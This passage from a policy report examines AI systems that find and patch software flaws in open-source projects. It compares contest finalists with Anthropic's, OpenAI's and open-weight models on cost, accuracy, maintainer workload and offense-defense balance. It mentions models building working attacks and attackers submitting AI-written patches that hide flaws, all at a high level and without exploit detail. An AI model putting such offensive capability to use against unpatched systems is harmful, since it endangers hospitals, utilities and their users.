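CNCF also warns people who report flaws that the final fix may look nothing like theirs. Maintainers know the code better and can often guide an AI model to a better patch. The PoV may therefore save them more time than the submitted patch, although the contest scored patches higher than PoVs.

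Even well-prepared reports create work when they arrive together. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 claimed flaws from Anthropic, 44 of them rated low. He entered them over several days to ease the load on curl's team. The finalists have also added to maintainers' work. FuzzingBrain's team submitted more than 40 reports in January 2026 alone, though it spread them over many projects.

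Some of the slowest responses came from projects that make software for devices and infrastructure. None of the five flaws reported in BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux, had a fix by February 2026. FuzzingBrain's team also found that repairs took longer at BusyBox, a set of basic tools for small devices, libmodbus, which communicates with industrial equipment, and V2X Hub, which connects vehicles with roadside systems. Apache projects and CUPS, by contrast, often fixed flaws within days. These are only a handful of projects, but they suggest that free reports may help least with the software small operators rely on.

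### Grants, coalitions and people who screen reports

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, manage the money and plan to give maintainers tools and expert help to handle AI-generated reports.

The $12.5 million is a large sum for this field, since Alpha-Omega had previously granted a little over $20 million in total. But its co-founder, Michael Winser, hopes to help "hundreds of thousands of projects", and split among 200,000 projects, the money would come to about $62 each. It could do much more if spent on shared tools and reviewers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

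Three months later, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint effort to repair flaws in important open-source software. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several security companies and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. They are providing engineers, security specialists and money.

Akrites has a shared response team and a single confidential process for reporting flaws. This should reduce duplicate reports and conflicting patches, the problem Torvalds described. The team works with each project's maintainers and sends fixes to the original project. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will take on that role itself, so reports about abandoned packages could still get a response.

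Akrites has also promised to help infrastructure operators install patches. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants the effort to judge its success by how many patches operators install, not how many it publishes. That is the right measure for a hospital, but the launch announcement reports no results. In it, the head of Endor Labs, a founding member that sells security products, warns that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in recent months had been patched. The company gives no source for the figure. Maintainers had fixed about half of the flaws found by FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta, but those two teams reported only 87 flaws and followed them up themselves.

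Poireault counts at least five such coalitions and projects announced between May and July 2026. Some have narrower aims than Akrites. Project Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, focuses on open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use, and another group serves the financial industry. In July, the US government added Gold Eagle, a program to collect reports of flaws and coordinate patches for open-source software and American infrastructure companies. A small country outside the US could use the resulting open-source fixes but would still need its own help installing them.

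Well-funded organizations also have trouble fixing flaws. The security chief of Chainguard, which supplies secured open-source software, told Poireault that banks with access to the best AI models had found flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

Another way to protect maintainers is to have people check reports before sending them, as OSTIF did for the real flaws found in the final. Ada Logics tested the issues over several rounds with help from the teams and Kudu Dynamics, one of the contest's organizers. The group then contacted maintainers privately with PoVs and advice on repairs, sometimes including a system's own patch. It kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to keep providing this help with reports and patches from the finalists' systems.

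Such checking can greatly reduce the load. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that began with thousands of unchecked findings from AI. After checking, six projects privately received 99 reports in all. That is still about 17 per project, but a volunteer could read them all.

However, checking takes time. Some projects had fixed their flaws by the time Ada Logics reproduced them, so it spent part of its effort on problems that no longer existed. Slow checking also leaves unfixed flaws open for longer.

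Software could do some of the sorting. Woeste recommends that the systems compare each finding with the project's threat model, which would have ruled out the exceptions in POI before anyone had to reproduce them. Developers are already building AI agents to do this. CNCF advises maintainers to write a threat model, with an LLM's help if necessary, and to keep it with the code, where people and scanning tools can find it. For a small project, this may be the easiest way to reduce unwanted reports. But an error in the threat model could make the tools reject a real flaw every time.

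### Slow progress with hospitals and utilities

DARPA has tried to connect the teams with infrastructure operators and their suppliers. It has briefed several of the councils through which US industries coordinate on security, including the one for health care. The results so far are modest. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations to search for flaws.

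Some organizations didn't understand how the system would work with their equipment. Others believed their own security staff were enough. A third group was interested but couldn't get permission, and Nighswander called this red tape the biggest limitation so far.

Fixing flaws is harder for operators than for most open-source projects. Many operators run highly customized hardware and software and struggle to test patches on it, and some of their devices can't be patched at all. Carney says conversations with these organizations often focus on the repair systems' ability to check patches. But those checks need a program's source code and tests, which usually only the supplier has.

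Carney also argues that the teams' work on open-source packages will benefit suppliers who never deal with the teams, because so many devices contain those packages. This is probably the most realistic way for the systems to help a small hospital, but it is slow because each fix has to go through the device maker before the hospital can install it.

Old equipment makes each of these steps harder. CNCF advises keeping software up to date, partly because a patch is less risky when little else has changed since the last version. A device that hasn't been updated in ten years may need ten years of other changes along with the patch, and the hospital can't easily take it out of service to test the result.

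## How the shared systems compare with the leading AI companies' own programs

Anthropic's searches of open-source software have found about 6,000 flaws that outside reviewers judged to be real, roughly 60 times as many as the finalist teams have reported since the contest. Maintainers have fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported, compared with at least 45 of the finalists'. Much of this lead comes from money and from models that few outsiders could use at the time. In tests that compare the models directly, freely available ones are about half a year behind.

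### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing rather than putting the model on general sale. Members use it to search for flaws in their own software and the open-source code they depend on. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. About 50 organizations had early access, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Anthropic promised participants $100 million in free model use and gave $4 million to open-source foundations.

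In the first month, the partners reported more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Much of that code is private, so outsiders can't check the total. Anthropic's own searches of open-source projects are easier to follow because the company publishes a running count.

| Figures published in | Reviewed by outside firms | Judged real | Reported to maintainers | Confirmed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
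| May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | 1,596 in 281 projects | 97 |
| November 2026 | 6,376 | 94.2% | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 |

The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The November figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*.

A rate of 94% is impressive for reports written by a model, but it covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes that small share to a shortage of people to check the findings. If reviewers started with the most promising candidates, the rest will contain a higher share of false reports.

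Part of the rise in the rate did not come from better reports. Between August 26 and November 2, the number of findings judged real grew by 1,433, while the number reviewed grew by only 1,368. Either reviewers changed their minds about at least 65 earlier findings, or Anthropic changed how it counts.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most critical outside audit. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, doubts the 94.2% figure partly because Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The withdrawals are a fair reason for doubt, but the duplicates are a weaker one because a flaw that someone else has already reported is still real.

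VulnCheck also points out that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed on November 2. That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches and VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalog of known flaws to Anthropic's work. But even 629 fixes would be only 12% of the reported flaws, whereas maintainers have fixed about half of those that FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta reported.

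The finalists' reports are not necessarily better than Anthropic's, since each team sent only a few dozen and followed them up in person. Many of Anthropic's reports are recent, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. A leading company's ability to find more flaws improves security only as fast as maintainers can fix them.

### Daybreak, Patch the Planet and the Linux kernel

OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, gained a branch for open-source projects in June 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. The branch, Patch the Planet, is the joint program with Trail of Bits mentioned earlier.

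In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 public code changes, of which maintainers had already merged 37. That is a much higher share than Anthropic's 12%, but the two figures aren't equivalent because some of the 64 changes were new tests or features, and the company's engineers had agreed on the work with the maintainers beforehand. When the engineers privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python networking library, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

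The finalists' systems depend on someone to supply harnesses, but in one result from that week, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote its own. Trail of Bits asked the model to find flaws in a heavily reviewed C library without saying how. In less than a day, it had built a complete fuzzing setup, with harnesses for a dozen parts of the library. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its own specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

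Trail of Bits built Buttercup and offers it for free, but in its account of the week, it credits OpenAI's models and coding agent, Codex. OpenAI is the partner, so the choice of tools was hardly neutral. Still, the company that knows Buttercup best was able to do the work with a general-purpose agent and good engineers.

The largest single result came in November 2026, when OpenAI ran an automated pipeline on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It found and validated 948 flaws and generated a patch for each. All were local privilege escalations, which let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The pipeline's stages resembled those of the finalists' systems. "Scout" and "analyst" agents looked for flaws, and the pipeline then validated them, assessed whether an attacker could use them and generated patches.

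The patches that OpenAI's model generated for the Linux kernel have not necessarily been merged, although OpenAI reports that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly. About a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. The remaining flaws, roughly 630, may have been new, and they still far outnumber those that all the finalists have found in all their targets.

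OpenAI also found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. This fits Team Atlanta's experience with patching, where a better model helped more than better software around it. The finding is discouraging for weaker defenders, because OpenAI had not released the model used in the kernel run (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*).

### What a flaw costs

The kernel run cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 per flaw. In the small OSS-CRS test described earlier, eight searches, each with a $50 limit on model fees, found seven flaws, for at most $57 per flaw. Taken at face value, these figures make the shared system at least 22 times cheaper per flaw.

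| | OpenAI's kernel run | OSS-CRS test |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $1.2 million | At most $400 |
| Flaws found | 948 | 7 |
| Model fees per flaw | About $1,270 | At most $57 |
| Serious flaws | All 948 give full control of the machine | One rated high severity |
| Target | The Linux kernel | Eight projects, some new to OSS-Fuzz |

The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in several ways. If only the one high-severity flaw counts, the OSS-CRS test cost up to $400 per serious flaw, and one flaw is too few for a reliable average. The kernel is also a much harder target, because specialists and automated tools have searched it for years, while some of the eight projects had barely been fuzzed. OpenAI's fees also covered more work per flaw, since its agents had to show that the flaw gave full control.

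The kernel run looks more expensive if a third of its flaws were already public, because each new one then cost about $1,900. Both figures leave out the cost of the computers that compiled and ran the software. Renting them would have added at most $43 per flaw in the OSS-CRS test.

Neither figure includes labor, which may be the largest cost. The experts who reviewed patches for Zhang and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per flaw. At that rate, 948 patches would take one person more than four months full-time, and kernel patches are probably harder to review than the contest's.

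The leading companies can also find flaws cheaply when they search for less serious ones. Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and produced several dozen findings for under $20,000, or a few hundred dollars each. The most serious let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The finalists' systems were not especially cheap in the 2025 final, where even RoboDuck spent about $1,600 per scoring patch, including computing. The type of flaw and the condition of the code seem to affect the cost at least as much as who owns the system.

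The finalists present lower cost as their main advantage. Cybersecurity Dive describes their services as much cheaper than the AI companies' tools and similarly effective. Trent Brunson, research director at Trail of Bits, warned that a company using Claude might spend $50,000 or $75,000 and find only trivial bugs.

That is a good argument for a spending limit, but it is little evidence of which system is better. The finalists' systems also use paid commercial models, and anyone can cap a general agent's spending. The finalists do save money by choosing what the expensive model reads, as RoboDuck does with its cheap first filter. The "similarly effective" claim has less support, because the contest systems were far behind the best general agents in PatchBench.

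The people making the claim also have commercial interests. Theori sells Xint, and Trail of Bits is a consultancy, though it has chosen not to commercialize Buttercup.

### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

Glasswing's totals can't show how much of the success was due to Mythos Preview, because the program provided a lot of money as well as a new model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to separate the two. It looked at 21 organizations and found that the number of their serious published flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Older models might also have found many of these flaws with the same spending.

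The evidence for a large improvement is much stronger for writing attacks than for finding flaws. In an experiment on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false reports and better judgment of severity. Those advantages still matter to volunteers who have to read the reports.

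Curl was a hard test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But those tools may have left little to find, in which case even a perfect model would have found few flaws.

Smaller models can recognize many of the same flaws once someone shows them where to look. The security startup AISLE reported that small open models could do this for several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", describes nine flaws found by Mythos Preview. Several other models could identify each one when pointed straight at it.

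Recognizing a flaw is much easier than discovering one. A real search covers thousands of files, nearly all of them harmless, and a small model that flags the real flaw may also flag hundreds that don't exist. A shared system can make up for some of this by using little compute to screen code and then trying to trigger whatever the model flags. This replaces some of the model's skill with more attempts, which is reasonable as long as each attempt takes little compute and a crash can confirm the result.

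Larger open-weight models need less help. Two security evaluations put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, for about half the price, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its successor, GLM-5.3, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel (TechSpot, 2026). This shows that a downloadable model can produce results on a similar scale to OpenAI's when someone runs it widely enough, although OpenAI counted different flaws and people may have rated their severity differently.

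*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison by the security company Echo. Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same code from three open-source projects, with the same search framework and checks. After removing repeats and false alarms, Echo had 121 distinct issues.

| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| All three models | 1 |
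| Two models | 20 |
| Only one model | 100 |

The totals imply that each model found about 48 issues on average, or 40% of the combined list. Anyone who relied on a single model, however advanced, would probably have missed many issues. Some of the difference between the models' results may be due to chance, since an LLM can find different flaws each time it searches the same code. Running one model three times and comparing the results would be a useful control.

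Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often. The company will therefore cut the time maintainers get before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. VulnCheck found that the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November.

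Both results can be true. Echo compared a limited search by each of three models, while many other people had months to search the same popular projects after Anthropic found its flaws. A flaw that one search has only a small chance of finding will probably turn up after enough searches. So a weaker model may find much of what a stronger one does, but later, and only if enough people run it.

The shared systems are still weak on flaws that don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using LLMs to look for such flaws, and the simplest methods worked best. Small teams can copy a simple method more easily than a complicated one, but they still need a capable model to run it.

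### Six to seven months behind

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, rests on the Cyber ECI, an index that combines scores from many tests into one. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, and asks when the best closed models had reached the same score. Suppose GLM-5.3 scored 150 in September and closed models first reached 150 in March. The lag would then be six months. (These scores are invented.)

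The index mostly measures skill at attack. When Epoch AI described it in June, it drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested whether a model could exploit a flaw or break into a simulated network. Only one focused explicitly on defense, and it tested whether a model could write rules for detecting attacks. None measured whether a patch was correct. Epoch AI also noted that no public test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. The figure of six to seven months is therefore only a rough guide to the gap in finding flaws, and it is of almost no use for judging the gap in repairing them.

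The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar figure using a different method. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker because it used few networks. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

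Open-weight models also cost less to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A defender with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts with the open model, which offsets some of the difference in skill.

An average lag can hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, US and UK government testers gave another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks that involved attacking known browser flaws. It never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore looks premature in arguing that open models had closed the gap by June.

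By September the argument was stronger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months before. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying a rival model without safeguards as dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

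All these estimates compare open models with closed models that testers can use. The leading companies also have unreleased models, such as the one used in the kernel run, so a weaker defender is more than six or seven months behind OpenAI or Anthropic. The size of the gap can't be determined without knowing what the companies haven't released.

### Who can use the strongest models

OSS-CRS users can swap models, so a shared system can improve as soon as a better model comes out. Its performance therefore depends largely on which models its owner is allowed to use.

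Access has widened since April. A second group of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries joined Glasswing, including some in health care, water and power, but the group includes only a tiny fraction of the world's hospitals and utilities. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals, and created three levels of access. OpenAI has a similar vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

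Approval does not solve the problem of bad patches, since Mierczuk and colleagues ran their tests through both companies' vetted programs.

Maintainers can also get the results without using the model themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically searches open-source projects for flaws with its strongest models. If Anthropic accepts a project's application, it sends the reports to the maintainer without a person checking them first. For a volunteer, this is far easier than setting up a finalist's system, and the model is better than most volunteers could afford.

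The early results vary widely. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, describes receiving 372 reports two weeks after applying (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and pancake tested them all and found no false alarms.

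Radare2 is a hobby project with more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, pancake. Earlier in the year, pancake had fixed everything found through early access to OpenAI's Daybreak, so Daybreak had missed the 372 flaws that Anthropic's program later found. A newer model may explain some of the difference. pancake also gives a lot of credit to Anthropic's software around the model, which compiles the program with a sanitizer, runs it and verifies each finding, much as the finalists' systems do.

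A batch like that can be hard to handle. Radare2's policy is to fix and publish known flaws within 24 hours, which one person can't do for 372 of them. A maintainer who runs a shared system can at least decide when to start and stop it.

OSS Scanner also doesn't help with private code. A small company that makes hospital equipment has to pay for a commercial model, or run an open one, to search its own software. Free help may run out even for open-source projects. Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription, but a project needs new searches as long as its code keeps changing.

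Governments can also interrupt access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on July 1. A hospital supplier could probably wait nineteen days for a routine search, but not if it needed the model to repair a flaw that attackers were already using. The episode gives small countries a reason to keep an alternative ready.

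An open-weight model is the obvious alternative, because no company or government can take back a copy that a defender has already downloaded. But the developer still decides when defenders can first download the model and run it on their own machines. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, which it held back to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

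## Whether public tools help defenders more than attackers

Attackers can also download the finalists' systems and the open-weight models, and use them to find and exploit the same flaws that maintainers are trying to repair. The tools therefore make weaker defenders safer only if defenders benefit more from each discovery than attackers do.

### Shared patches, early scans and repairs

One patch can protect everyone who installs it. If a volunteer repairs the invented image library, a thousand hospitals can install the fix without searching for the flaw themselves. But one attack also works on every unpatched copy. In 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, causing more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

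Defenders can also search code before anyone depends on it. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the contest's scans followed the normal routine of open-source development, so a project could run them on new code as it arrives. Attackers can read a public project's new code just as early, but they have few machines to attack until users install it. Defenders don't have this advantage with flaws in software already in use.

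Attackers have little use for repairs, so the published systems' ability to write them mainly helps defenders. But it may save maintainers less time than the contest's scoring suggests. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said reports rarely contain fixes, but that writing the fix is usually quick. Deciding whether a report describes a real security flaw takes longer, and a PoV helps with only part of that decision.

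Attackers can also send patches. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that overworked maintainers may accept repairs that secretly add a flaw. The 2026 paper cites research in which such attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defenses caught only about 62% of them. A project that accepts AI-written patches from strangers still needs someone to read them.

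### One flaw and nobody's consent

A defender has to find a flaw, repair it correctly, persuade a maintainer to accept the patch and get users to install it. An attacker can skip the last three steps. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because a failed attempt usually does them little harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that critical industries need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools.

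One flaw is not always enough for an attacker. A proof of vulnerability may only crash a program, and taking control of it requires more work, although the newest AI models can now do much of that work. *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that most attacks involve several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. This helps a bank with a security team more than a small utility with nobody monitoring its systems.

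Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw in unpatched copies. In a delta scan, a system looks for flaws that a code change introduced. A security fix is the reverse of such a change, so a tool that is good at delta scans could probably also work out what a fix repaired.

Even before AI, attackers could write attacks faster than many organizations installed patches. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 attack programs that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to write a working attack. Health care's 491-day average for patching was far too slow even then. A company that installed updates within two weeks had a good chance of patching in time, but two weeks may be too long now that attackers need only hours. Murphy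 and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks.

Murphy and Stone expect slow organizations to be affected most by a different change, which is that more criminals will find them worth attacking. Many have escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, small hospitals and utilities will no longer be too obscure to target.

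So far, there is little sign that finding more flaws has led to more attacks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 large US companies and organizations with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Their flaw disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese companies without access, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. The 13 organizations also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

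That count is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The number of zero-days that attackers exploited also didn't fall, so there is no proof yet that the extra searching took useful flaws away from them. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that limit, so the early result may not last. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes.

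### When more searching starts to favor defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If the two sides' discoveries are independent, the expected number of flaws left open to the attacker is

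*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides find the same number. If each finds 10, the attacker can still use nine. That number peaks at 25 when each finds 50, then falls to 16 at 80 each and about five at 95. When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Beyond 50, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds.

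Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to automated tools, which act like an increase in both sides' effort. Their model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them, so they have good reason to scan each change before release.

### An illustration: 80 flaws against 60

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker with a capability leader's tools can find 80, and a weaker defender with a shared tool can find 60. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can still use.

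| | The two sets of finds are independent | The leader's tools find everything the shared tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender fixes and installs all 60 | 32 | 20 |
| Defender fixes and installs half of the 60 | 56 | 50 |

If the shared tool and the attacker find flaws independently, the tool finds 48 of the attacker's 80 flaws, and repairing those leaves 32. The other 12 flaws it finds are real, but fixing them doesn't stop this attacker. If all 60 flaws the tool finds are among the attacker's 80, repairing them leaves only 20. With half the repairs in place, the attacker loses 24 flaws in the independent case and 30 when all 60 overlap.

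A small difference in how many flaws two tools find can therefore become a large difference in how many stay open. In the independent case, a defender with the leader's own tools would fix 80 flaws and leave 16 open. With the shared tool, the defender would find 60, a quarter fewer, but leave 32 open, twice as many. Even if the shared tool found 80, a defender who installed only half the repairs would leave 48 open, three times as many as with the leader's tools.

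Better tools can also leave a defender less safe if repairs are installed slowly. Suppose both tools improve by a quarter, so that the attacker finds all 100 flaws and the defender finds 75. If the defender installs every repair, the number of flaws left open to the attacker falls from 32 to 25. If the defender installs only half, it rises from 56 to about 63.

A weaker defender can also benefit from other people's searches of shared code. Suppose a friendly leader independently finds 80 flaws and shares the repairs. Those repairs and the shared tool's would together cover 92 of the 100 flaws. About six flaws would stay open to the attacker if everyone installed all the repairs, compared with 43 if they installed half.

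Some real flaws are more useful to attackers than others, and a defender can repair the worst ones first. That could reduce the danger more than one would expect from these totals.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The older evidence suggests that searchers mostly find different flaws. Ablon and Bogart estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws known to a private group within a year. The figure was under 1% within 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. These rates are probably too low, because the data would not include people who found a flaw and kept it secret.

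*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked instead at more than 2,600 flaws reported to software developers. Of these, 12.7% had been found by at least two independent parties, with rates from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. The first version of the study gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included duplicates, later removed, that Google's testing software had generated.

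RAND's comparison more closely resembles one between attackers and defenders, because it compares a secret collection of flaws with publicly discovered ones. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who search for flaws to exploit may use different methods from people who report them. If so, a defender could repair many flaws without finding the ones an attacker holds.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the chance that the defender has also found one of the attacker's flaws equals the share of all flaws the defender has found. Rates of 6% to 22% would put the searches of that period well below one half, the point below which extra effort by both sides helps attackers. Rescorla had similarly argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, repairing those flaws does little to stop attacks. But *The Benefits of Vulnerability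 Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought different automated tools might find the same flaws more often than different people do, which would favor defenders. The evidence from AI searches is mixed. In the Echo test that Mitchell describes, one model found about 16% of the issues another had found, which is within the range of the 2017 studies. The overlap was much higher in OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, where about a third of the flaws it found were already under public discussion.

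In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheap models could find 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had already discovered with its AI system. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and the best open-weight model found 62. All ten models together found 85. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, which made the task much easier than a real search. The median model also found only 31% of the flaws in C, a language used in much infrastructure software, compared with 81% of those in JavaScript.

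Older public models did poorly on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), each model had three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found three flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to give a reliable success rate, but an attacker with a stronger model could know of flaws that a weaker model misses.

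The independent column of the illustration is therefore probably more realistic for a single search, but more searches increase the overlap. Simecek and colleagues found that 12 attempts divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts with the best single model found 65 for $128. Either a group of small defenders or a group of criminals could divide the work this way.

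Overlap also makes secrecy less useful. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that attackers no longer need a published report to learn about a flaw, because they can ask their own model. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks attackers and defenders now both have to work out which findings are real.

The Linux kernel accordingly updated its guide for people who report flaws with version 7.4 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Flaws found by AI now go through the public process without a period of secrecy. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that others find these flaws so quickly that secrecy only delays the repair. The change should help users who update quickly, but it could hurt owners of old devices, since attackers who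 didn't know about a flaw can read the report too.

Early signs suggest that defenders may be catching up on Linux. Torvalds thinks the flood of patches prompted by AI may have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). In BPF, one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. But fewer patches could also mean that current models have reached their limit while many flaws remain. For example, after the maintainer of Radare2, another open-source project, had fixed every flaw that one company's program found, another company's program found 372 more.

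### Where sharing doesn't reach

Sharing tools and repairs works best for open-source code that many people use. Only the owner of closed-source software can run the finalists' systems on it, and the owner gets no help from other people's repairs. A hospital's custom program may also have no other users to share the cost of a search. Commercial products still benefit when their suppliers update the open-source parts.

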